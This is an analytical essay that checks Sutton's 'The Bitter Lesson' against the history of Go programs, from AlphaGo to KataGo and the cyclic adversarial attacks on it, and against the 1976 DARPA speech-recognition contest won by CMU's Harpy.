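GNU Go's documentation describes a Monte Carlo option whose playouts could use an approximation of MoGo's early rules.

Couëtoux and colleagues list patterns, expert rules and opening books among the older components that tree-search programs kept or reintroduced, but programmers changed how they used these components. Most patterns now only made a move more likely, so the search could still choose a move that the patterns didn't favor. DeepMind's researchers also wrote in their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero that the earlier tree-search programs "used substantial domain expertise".

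Other parts of the older programs fit Sutton's description better. Programs came to score the whole board using playouts, so a new program could do without the elaborate analysis of groups, influence and territory that people like Fotland had spent years writing.

The delay after 1993 is the best evidence for "or worse". Brügmann had published half of the eventual solution, but 13 years passed before Coulom and others added tree search. Researchers' commitment to knowledge-based methods may have contributed to the delay, though Gobble's poor results and the slower computers of the time were also good reasons to look elsewhere.

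## What AlphaGo took from human players and what AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by copying human players and used some hand-made Go features. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used neither human games nor hand-made features and was much stronger, so it fits Sutton's account of Go far better. But AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that still used both, had already achieved about three quarters of the rating gain from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero.

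### How AlphaGo learned

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages. In the first stage, DeepMind trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, to imitate human players. The network learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The best version predicted 57.0% of the players' moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

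Besides the stones on the board and the order of recent moves, the network received inputs that people had programmed. These included the number of empty points beside each block, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder would succeed. Another input marked moves that would fill one of the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Most of these inputs follow directly from the rules, but the ladder and eye inputs are small pieces of Go knowledge.

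A network given only the raw board and move history predicted 55.7% of moves, compared with 57.0% for a larger network that also had the extra inputs. Part of that difference came from network size, since the extra inputs added only 0.7 points between two networks of the same size. They mattered more in play. When AlphaGo's search used the network without them, it won 34% of its games against the normal version, a loss of about 115 Elo points.

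The second stage was self-play. DeepMind copied the human-trained network and had the copy play about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made all the copy's moves in a game slightly more likely if it won and slightly less likely if it lost. After one day, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

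In the third stage, DeepMind trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on human games alone, the network memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games, far more than any collection of human games contained, and took one position from each. This brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The human-trained network still chose the opening moves of each self-play game, followed by one random move, before the self-play network took over.

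### How AlphaGo used its networks in search

AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. It used the policy network to help choose which moves to examine. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, in which the program quickly played the game from that position to the end. If the value network gave a position 0.4, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the player lost the playout, which counted as −1, the position scored (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3.

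The playouts needed a much faster way to choose moves, because the policy network took 3 milliseconds per move. DeepMind used a simple model that took 2 microseconds and predicted 24.2% of human moves. It relied on about 110,000 small patterns of stones and a few rules, such as saving stones from capture. People chose the kinds of pattern and wrote the rules, and training on 8 million positions from human games set their weights. This part of AlphaGo came directly from the older programs, though Silver and colleagues say it contained less hand-made knowledge than the best of those programs.

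AlphaGo also left out several older techniques, and Sutton's word "irrelevant" is fair for these. It had no opening book and did not use progressive widening. It dropped RAVE, the rapid move estimates that had given MoGo its largest gain, because they no longer seemed to help once a policy network was suggesting moves.

"The Bitter Lesson" understates the value of what AlphaGo learned from human players. DeepMind tested versions of the program with one part missing, all on a single machine. The full program had a rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the playouts. It fell furthest, by 813 points to 2,077, when a simpler pattern-based model replaced the human-trained policy network in suggesting moves. Running the full program on 176 GPUs instead of 8, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only 250 points.

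Search mattered more than any of these parts. The policy network playing by itself was rated 1,517, almost 1,400 points below the full program. AlphaGo's strength came from combining tree search, a general method, with networks that had learned partly from human examples.

### Why the weaker network worked better

The self-play policy network easily beat the human-trained one in head-to-head games, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trained the network to pick the single best move.

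Variety could help because AlphaGo's search can miss the best move if the network puts nearly all its probability on another one. The search adds a bonus to each move's average value. For an untried move, the bonus is 5 × the network's probability for the move × √(simulations so far). After 400 simulations, that is 100 times the probability. Suppose the favourite move has an average value of 0.3, and the search hasn't tried the best move, which starts with a value of 0. If the network gives the best move a probability of 0.001, its bonus is only 0.1 and the search still doesn't try it. If the probability is 0.05, the bonus is 5, so the search would have tried the move well before the 400th simulation.

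By contrast, AlphaGo played better when its value network had learned from games by the self-play policy than from games by the human-trained one. Sutton's claim that learning a value function by self-play was important in Go is accurate for AlphaGo. But AlphaGo learned to suggest moves better from human examples than from self-play, at least with the self-play method DeepMind had in 2015.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

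AlphaGo Zero changed that method. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that started from random play and never saw a human game, two months before DeepMind announced AlphaZero. It used one network for both jobs, suggesting moves and estimating the winner, and it did without playouts. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The best network so far played games against itself in batches of 25,000, with a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
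2. Training adjusted the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. The network learned to predict the winner and to match the search's choice of moves.
3. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

AlphaGo Zero's main advance was to use search during training. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from whether it won or lost, but the result of a 200-move game is weak evidence about any single move. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the search instead. AlphaZero later learned chess the same way.

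The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict human moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves more accurately, at 54.3% against 49.0% for the self-play version, so AlphaGo Zero's greater strength came partly from playing less like a person.

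The two networks had the same structure, so the comparison is clean in that respect. But the self-play network learned from about 30 times as many games as AlphaGo's human collection contained, and generating those games took a great deal of computation. The experiment shows that imitation alone reaches a limit that self-play can pass. It doesn't show whether a program that starts with human games and then continues with self-play ends up better or worse. AlphaGo Master is closer to a test of that.

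AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups would live. It found common corner sequences from professional play and later replaced some of them with new ones. It was slow to learn ladders, although they are among the first things a human player learns. AlphaGo had received information about ladders as an input.

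### The knowledge that remained

Silver and colleagues list four kinds of Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still used and that someone would have to replace for another game:

- the rules;
- a precise scoring system for training games, because the usual human rules can't score a game that stops before the borders are settled;
- the grid shape of the board, which the network's input matches;
- the symmetries of Go, which mean that rotating or reflecting the board, or exchanging the colours, doesn't change the game apart from the points that compensate the second player.

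As with AlphaZero, none of this is advice on how to play. AlphaGo Zero could fill its own eyes, a move excluded from all earlier programs. The phrase "without human knowledge" in the title is accurate for hand-written strategy and human examples, but the last two items are design assumptions. The fourth also goes directly against Sutton's recommendation, because symmetries are among the things he says researchers should not build in. DeepMind used them to turn each training position into eight.

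Sutton could have cited a finding about symmetry from the earlier AlphaGo paper. Some researchers had built symmetry into the network by forcing its filters to treat all rotations and reflections alike. According to Silver and colleagues, this may work well in small networks but makes large ones worse, because it stops them from recognising asymmetrical patterns. DeepMind's programs rotated the positions instead and did not constrain the filters. Knowledge of symmetry could therefore help or hurt, depending on where people put it and how large the network was.

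### How much came from removing human knowledge

DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero with a network twice as deep. It played 29 million games over 40 days. DeepMind compared it with the earlier versions in a tournament that allowed five seconds a move. Those versions included AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

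| Program | Elo rating | Processors for the networks | Human games in training | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | yes, at the start | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | no | no |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | not stated | no | no |

The Master row is important because Master had the same type of network, self-play method and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it kept the hand-made inputs and playouts of AlphaGo Lee. The rating rose by 1,119 points from Lee to Master and by 327 from Master to Zero, so 77% of the total rise came while the program still used human games and hand-made features.

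A rating lead of 327 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%. In a separate match of 100 games with two hours for each player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points, close to the lead in the ratings.

The 1,119-point gap is harder to check, because at that distance the weaker program should win only about one game in 600. Silver and colleagues also warn that games between versions of the same program inflate the ratings. They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, but Master and Zero are both far above the level those matches can measure. The 77% share is therefore approximate.

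### Better networks as an explanation

A separate test shows that much of the first gain could have come from the new network design. AlphaGo Lee used two convolutional networks, one for moves and one for values. AlphaGo Zero used a single residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. DeepMind trained four networks, covering each combination of the old and new designs, on the same 2 million self-play games.

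Changing to residual networks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. The second gain came partly from saving computation, but Silver and colleagues think it mattered more that training one network on both tasks gave it a better general representation of the game.

The two gains add up to roughly the whole gap between Lee and Master, but the new design may not explain all of it. The tests used AlphaGo Zero's games and search, while Master also had a new training method and Lee had 12 times as many chips. Still, the tests show that a better network could add several times the 327 points between Master and Zero without changing how much human knowledge the program used.

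The last 327 points don't measure the harm done by human knowledge either, because AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made inputs and the playouts all at once, and DeepMind did not report how long Master had trained. Zero might have won because the human games had made Master's play worse, because the playouts were inaccurate, or because Zero had trained for longer. Training a second Master for 40 days, as Zero was, with only the human games removed would have distinguished between these explanations.

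By 2017, nobody needed human games or hand-written strategy to build the strongest Go program, which strongly supports Sutton's view of the long run. The Go results also support his emphasis on search, since AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,100 Elo points when its network played without it. But the evidence that human knowledge made the programs worse is much weaker. The residual network seems to have helped more than removing that knowledge did, and it was a new idea in network design as well as a way to use more computation.

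### KataGo and the return of Go features

AlphaGo Zero's approach required a lot of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program designed to need less. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or roughly 50 times as much computation.

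Some of Wu's improvements were general and some were specific to Go. He restored inputs of the kind AlphaGo Zero had removed, including ladders and the number of empty points beside a block. He also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, and it is trained only on who won, it needs many games to correct the mistake. Training it on who owned each point as well shows that the error was in the corner, so it can correct the mistake much sooner.

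To measure the effect of each change, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving one component out of each version. The table shows how many points each version lost and how much longer the full program would have needed if it had learned at the slower rate.

| Component removed | Type | Elo points lost | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 times |
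| Sharing information across the whole board | general | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go inputs and two small rules for ending games | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | general | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forcing and then discounting trial moves | general | 53 | 1.25 times |

If the effects multiply, the two Go-specific changes made training about 2.6 times as efficient and the four general ones about 3.6 times. These figures come from short runs, and Wu thought they understated the total gain because several changes were still becoming more useful when the runs ended. He concluded that AlphaZero's success without Go-specific inputs was "far from obsoleting them".

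A factor of 2.6 is useful, but computation that doubles every two years would provide it in less than three years. By the same rough measure, MoGo's patterns had been equivalent to about 11 years of this growth, although that figure concerned computation during play. In 2019, hand-made features still reduced the computation needed to train a Go program, but a strong program no longer required them. This is closer to Sutton's general argument about the short term than to his claim that such knowledge proved irrelevant.

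### A weakness that people can exploit

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It learned to let KataGo surround one of its own groups with a ring of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not recognize that the ring was in danger until it was too late, a mistake no good human player would make. The adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo, though it was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

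The same method, called a cyclic attack, also worked on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs that learned in a similar way. People can understand and use the attack themselves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own, which from December 2022 started some self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The second alternated nine times between training an adversary to find new attacks and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't assume that nearby points matter most to each other.

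All three failed against newly trained adversaries, as these examples show.

| Program | New attack's win rate | Program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-written positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

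The repairs helped against attacks that the programs had already faced. KataGo's repaired networks, for example, never lost to the original adversary. But an attack with a slightly different ring beat them again, although people find all the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo ran 512 simulations a move, well above what it needs for superhuman play.

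Wu had suspected that convolution caused the weakness, because a convolutional network might evaluate a group by looking only at small areas. But the vision transformer lost too, so convolution is probably not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely faces opponents who build rings, so it can learn a way of evaluating groups that works in nearly all of its own games but fails badly elsewhere.

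This weakness counts against treating AlphaGo Zero as proof that self-play discovers everything people know about Go. Self-play missed something that amateurs learn easily, and KataGo's developer responded by adding human-made positions to its training. Those positions didn't fix the weakness either, and more search made most of the attacks less effective without stopping them. The older programs built on human knowledge are not an alternative, because they are far weaker in ordinary play.

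There is still no sign of a complete fix. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million self-play games to KataGo's training site since 2020. The site lists new software in 2025 and stronger networks in March and April 2026, but no fix for cyclic attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of the 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries. The site's ratings can't show whether the weakness remains, because they come only from games between KataGo networks.

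In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone head start and ordinary play. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, says that Shin used long, well-known corner sequences to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. He won by 4.5 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from Hong Kong's 信報, puts his starting lead in the final game at 18.5 points and his winning margin at 11.5. KataGo therefore gained ground even in the games it lost, but not enough to make up for the two stones.

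## Who won the speech-recognition contest of the 1970s

Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), won the contest that Sutton describes. It relied on a hand-written grammar and rules, also hand-written, for how words run together, and it used less computation than any of the other three finalists. Its designers took its basic structure from an earlier hidden Markov model (HMM) system but removed some of the probabilities. Sutton's claim that HMM-based methods did "much more computation" and "won out" is therefore wrong about the contest, although it fits an earlier comparison between two CMU systems quite well.

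### The programme and its targets

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell proposed five years of research on computers that could understand speech. DARPA, then called ARPA, funded the work until 1976. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014), the group recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from the acoustic signal up to the meaning of a sentence. The programme as a whole was therefore an attempt to solve the problem with human knowledge.

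The group also set specific targets for 1976, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list in full. The main ones were:

- connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and with only slight tuning for each speaker;
- a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task;
- less than 10% semantic error;
- a response within a few times the length of the speech, on a machine that ran 100 million instructions a second.

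The last target allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A semantic error was a misinterpreted request, so a wrong word didn't count if the system still looked up the right thing. In one test of CMU's Hearsay-II, for example, the system got at least one word wrong in 19% of sentences but made the wrong database query for only 9%.

CMU and the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) each built complete systems, while System Development Corporation (SDC) worked with Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Other laboratories contributed research on phonetics. Four systems reached the final tests in September 1976: Harpy and Hearsay-II from CMU, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") from BBN, and one from SDC. SRI also designed a system but ran it only with a simulated word recogniser.

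The groups competed in the sense that they had the same targets and deadline, but each chose its own task, grammar and speakers. Only the two CMU systems worked on the same task. Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, writes that Harpy won "the DARPA challenge", which is a fair description. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, agree that Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets.

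None of the four finalists was a full HMM system. CMU had built one, called Dragon, and demonstrated it in April 1974, more than two years before the final tests.

### How a hidden Markov model works

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), each unseen state, such as a speech sound, produces something the computer can observe, such as a measurement of the signal. The model needs transition probabilities, which give the chance that one state follows another, and emission probabilities, which give the chance that a state produces a particular measurement. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

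Take the word "see", which is an *s* followed by an *ee*, and suppose that the computer can only label each short slice of sound as a hiss or a hum. An *s* produces a hiss 80% of the time and a hum 20% of the time. An *ee* produces a hiss 10% of the time and a hum 90%. After each slice, the *s* continues with a probability of 0.6 or changes to *ee* with a probability of 0.4, and once the *ee* has started it continues to the end. The computer receives a hiss, a hiss and a hum. If the word starts with *s*, three sequences could have produced them:

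- *s, s, s*: 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.046
- *s, s, ee*: 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.138
- *s, ee, ee*: 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.1) × (1 × 0.9) = 0.029

The best explanation is two slices of *s* and one of *ee*. The computer decides which word someone said by comparing this result with the best result for every other word.

Real speech has far too many sequences to list, but the computer doesn't need to list them. If two paths reach the same state at the same time, whatever comes next will multiply both by the same numbers, so the worse path can never catch up. The computer can therefore keep only the best path into each state:

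best(t, j) = the largest value, over all states i, of best(t − 1, i) × P(j follows i) × P(measurement t, given j)

This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best of all possible sequences, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the speech. It is general in Sutton's sense, since nothing in the formula is specific to speech.

### Dragon against Hearsay-I

*Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) describes how Dragon applied this idea to whole sentences. James Baker, then a doctoral student at CMU, combined a grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of the sounds into one network of states. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence, and Dragon searched all of them. Dragon contained hand-written knowledge too, in the grammar and the dictionary. Unlike its rivals, it represented all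 its knowledge in the same form, so one simple search could use everything at once.

CMU's earlier system, Hearsay-I, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning. Each module could propose words, and the others rated them. The system extended the most promising partial sentence first and returned to another if that one failed. For spoken chess moves, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense.

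Raj Reddy, who led the CMU group, compared Hearsay-I and Dragon in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. He gives an average sentence error of 69% for Hearsay-I and 51% for Dragon over a range of tasks. Hearsay-I got 45% of words wrong, and Baker's results imply that Dragon got about 17% wrong. But Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower. It needed 14 to 50 million instructions for each second of speech, compared with 3 to 15 million for Hearsay-I.

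This comparison best fits Sutton's account, because Dragon, an HMM system, did much more computation than Hearsay-I, a system of expert modules, and made fewer mistakes. DARPA funded both. But the comparison was within one university, on vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, and Dragon still got half of the sentences wrong. Hearsay-I also did much better on chess, a task for which its builders had trained it carefully. Its sentence error there was 21% and its word error 7%, and it used only 2 million instructions per second of speech.

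### Hearsay-II and HWIM

Hearsay-II was CMU's main speech project from 1973 to 1976. It had more modules, called knowledge sources, than Hearsay-I, and they communicated through a shared data structure called the blackboard. One knowledge source might record a possible syllable on the blackboard. Another could combine syllables into a word, and a third could use the grammar to predict which words might come next. A scheduler selected the step that looked most promising.

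Erman and colleagues describe how Hearsay-II processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which a user might ask when searching for documents. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a check against the sound eliminated 277 of them. The system had already recognised "and Feldman" at the end of the sentence, so it worked backwards from there to "Feigenbaum", "by" and "any", and then joined this phrase to "are any".

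Hearsay-II therefore depended on search as well as knowledge, so both sides in the contest used search. Its designers described understanding speech as a search through possible interpretations, in which they used knowledge to keep the number small. In one experiment, they replaced the scheduler with one that ran every available step in no particular order. The share of sentences with a wrong word rose from 29% to 48%, and the processing time more than doubled.

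HWIM answered questions about travel plans and had a structure very similar to Hearsay-II's, but it was more statistical in how it combined the ratings from its knowledge sources. Hearsay-II used improvised rules, whereas HWIM used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. BBN calibrated each source's ratings with statistics on how well it had performed. One of HWIM's search strategies could guarantee that the first complete sentence it found was the highest-rated one it could find.

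### How Harpy worked

Bruce Lowerre, another of Reddy's students, built Harpy after studying which design choices mattered in Hearsay-I and Dragon. As Lowerre explains in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities.

A separate program built the network before anyone spoke to Harpy:

1. It turned the grammar into a network of words. In a small example grammar, "please" could lead to "help" or "show", and either of these to "me" or "us".
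2. It replaced each word with a small graph of the ways people pronounce it.
3. It applied rules for what happens where two words meet. In "please show", for instance, the *z* sound at the end of "please" tends to merge into the *sh*.

For the 1,011-word task, the finished network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a piece of speech sound, and took 13 hours to build. Harpy then had to find the path that best matched the signal. It calculated a score for each node like this:

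score(t, j) = match(t, j) + the best score(t − 1, i) among the nodes i that can lead to j

Here match(t, j) measures how well the sound at step t fits node j. The formula has the same structure as Dragon's, but it adds scores where Dragon multiplied probabilities. It also has no term for how likely j is to follow i; a transition is either allowed or not.

This difference can change which word the system recognizes. Suppose that after "show" people say "me" 80% of the time and "us" 20% of the time, and that the sound has a probability of 0.1 if the word was "me" and 0.3 if it was "us". An HMM with these transition probabilities chooses "me", because 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 is larger than 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Harpy scores only the match with the sound, so it chooses "us".

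Harpy also used beam search to avoid searching the whole network. At each step it found the path with the best score and discarded every path that was worse by more than a fixed amount. If the best path scored −50 and the limit was 20, Harpy kept a path that scored −58 and dropped one that scored −75. When many paths had similar scores, it kept them all and slowed down, and when one path was clearly ahead, it kept only a few. It usually had to match only about 3% of the nodes, or some 450 out of 15,000. Unlike Dragon's search, beam search can discard the correct path, and Lowerre set the limit by trial and error.

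Baker's results for Dragon give a rough idea of how much work Harpy's shortcuts saved. Dragon took about 20.9 seconds to process each second of speech, plus 0.067 seconds for each state in its network. At that rate, Baker's largest network, with 2,356 states, took 179 seconds, and a network of 15,000 states would have taken 1,026. If Reddy's top figure of 50 million instructions was for Baker's largest network, a full search of the 15,000-state network would have needed about 290 million, just within the programme's limit, while Harpy needed 28 million. Part of the saving came from dividing the signal into longer segments than Dragon, which processed 100 slices for each second of speech. The estimate also assumes that Dragon would have needed a network as large as Harpy's.

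### The results of September 1976

Erman and colleagues give these figures for the final systems. The column for possible next words shows the branching factor, which is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech | Possible next words | Test sentences | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 | 184 | 5 |
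| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 9% | 85 | 33 | 22 | 1 |
| Hearsay-II, more complex grammar | 26% | 85 | 46 | 22 | 1 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 | 54 | 1 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 | 124 | 3 |

Harpy made the fewest errors and used the least computation, less than a tenth of what the programme allowed. HWIM used almost 18 times as much as Harpy and misunderstood more than half of its sentences. If Sutton's sentence refers to this contest, its claim about computation is backwards.

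The table is much less useful for ranking Harpy against HWIM and SDC, because HWIM and SDC had harder tasks. HWIM's task allowed 196 possible next words, compared with 33 for Harpy, which makes about 260,000 times as many possible seven-word sentences. CMU also adapted its systems to each speaker using about 20 training sentences, while HWIM and SDC were not adapted this way. But CMU tested in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the quiet rooms used for the other two.

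Hearsay-II's results show how much the grammar mattered. Its error rate almost tripled when the average number of possible next words rose from 33 to 46. In a separate test on 34 sentences, it made more errors with a 250-word vocabulary and a loose grammar (20.6%) than with a 1,011-word vocabulary and a tight grammar (11.8%). HWIM might have done far better on CMU's task, and Harpy might have done worse on BBN's. Erman and colleagues call comparisons between the systems "extremely difficult".

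Harpy and Hearsay-II can be compared directly because they had the same task and grammar. But Hearsay-II's 9% error rate on 22 sentences means only two mistakes, so the difference from Harpy's 5% could be chance. Reddy gives Hearsay-II a higher error rate, 16% on about 100 sentences, which makes it more likely that Harpy was more accurate. The difference in speed is clearer. The table implies that Hearsay-II did about three times as much computation, and Reddy puts it at 2 to 20 times slower.

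### Why Harpy beat Hearsay-II

Erman and colleagues suggest three main reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy, one of which is that it could search more widely. Its network was built before anyone spoke, so each step of the search took little computation, and Harpy could keep following a path that contained several poor matches. Hearsay-II spent much of its time choosing its next step and had to drop interpretations earlier, sometimes including the correct one. This supports Sutton's view of search, but Harpy's wider search came from efficient design, and it used less computation in total than Hearsay-II.

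Harpy also won because it had better knowledge. Its rules for how words run together were more comprehensive than Hearsay-II's. Erman and colleagues call this an accident of how the two systems developed, since nothing prevented Hearsay-II from using the same rules. The contest was therefore between two systems that both used knowledge about speech.

The third reason was that Harpy's designers could test and correct it much more thoroughly, because it ran quickly and they had settled its structure early. Hearsay-II's builders reorganised its knowledge sources only weeks before the deadline. This fits Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system, although the problem was more the elaborate mechanism for coordinating the knowledge than the knowledge itself.

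Reddy's own summary weighs against Sutton's conclusion. He wrote that speech understanding was one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate. Harpy's network shows why, since every rule that excludes a word or a pronunciation also removes paths from the search. Reddy later thought that Hearsay-I's organisation could have met the programme's targets with the knowledge of speech sounds available by the time the programme ended. He was judging his own group's work, but he had led the teams on both sides of the comparison and had no obvious reason to favour one.

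Harpy also used the knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract that Sutton attributes to the losing side. It had a dictionary of pronunciations and a template for each speech sound. The templates were based on linear prediction, a technique that approximates the vocal tract as a filter.

### How far Harpy supports the essay

The best defence of *The Bitter Lesson* is that Harpy belonged to the same family as Dragon. Huang and colleagues, who include the builder of Dragon and the leader of the CMU group, classify the systems this way. They say that Hearsay used semi-independent modules, whereas Dragon, Harpy and CMU's later Sphinx systems all used "a single, relatively simple modeling principle" and represented every level of knowledge as a hidden Markov process.

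That doesn't quite agree with Reddy's statement soon after the contest that the systems after Dragon "do not use the Markov Model". In 1980, Erman and colleagues, including Reddy, called Harpy's network a Markov network. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Harpy worked much like an HMM in which all permitted transitions have equal weight, so it had the structure and search of an HMM without the statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow which. It did learn some things from data. Lowerre used partly automatic methods to derive the sound templates and pronunciations from recordings, so they combined hand-written knowledge with examples of human speech.

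Sutton is also right that many experts underestimated this approach. Huang and colleagues recall that linguists and AI researchers doubted that anything as simple as a Markov process could represent language. Ney and Ortmanns (1999) write in *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition* that in the late 1970s a number of experts expected progress to come from abandoning "primitive techniques" such as statistical pattern recognition and beam search.

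Ney and Ortmanns also quote the speech scientist Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the DARPA programme. Klatt wrote that searching a graph of expected sounds might look naive to a specialist in phonetics, but could work very well "if the proper acoustic-phonetic details are embodied in the structure". The success of such a simple search favours Sutton, but Klatt thought it succeeded because people had put the right knowledge into the network.

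Sutton's claim would be more accurate if it said that one uniform search over a single network beat a collection of separate expert modules. That is still evidence for general methods, and it became more important when HMMs spread through the field in the following decade, helped by statistical work IBM had done outside the programme. But the 1976 result alone doesn't show that statistics beat knowledge, or that the winner needed more computation.

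Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, did not expect Harpy's design to prevail on harder problems. They thought that researchers would struggle to fit more complex kinds of knowledge into such a simple network, and that the network would become very large. But they also noted that larger networks might become feasible because memory and processing were getting cheaper, which is close to Sutton's own argument.

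## How human knowledge left speech recognition after the 1970s

IBM was already developing statistical methods for speech recognition outside DARPA's programme at the time of the 1976 contest, so the contest did not start the shift to statistics. The rest of the field adopted these methods during the 1980s. Sutton's broader claim is more accurate, because over the next 40 years researchers replaced one piece of hand-written knowledge after another with numbers learned from recorded speech. But the change was slow, and many commercial speech recognisers still relied on a pronunciation dictionary and an HMM when he posted the essay in March 2019.

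### IBM's work outside the contest

DARPA's programme ended in a dispute over whether it had met its goals. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), nobody had fully worked out at the start how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers thought the programme had missed its goals. Lawrence Roberts, who started the programme, had intended to fund five more years of research, but DARPA dropped that plan and did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until 1984.

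IBM had set up its own speech group in early 1972. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group that summer, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) that IBM feared computers would become so powerful that nobody would need better ones, and speech recognition looked likely to use a lot of computing power. This motive suits Sutton's argument. IBM's researchers attended DARPA's meetings but did not compete. Jelinek published a paper on recognising continuous speech by statistical methods in April 1976, five months before the final tests, so the result of the contest can't have prompted the paper.

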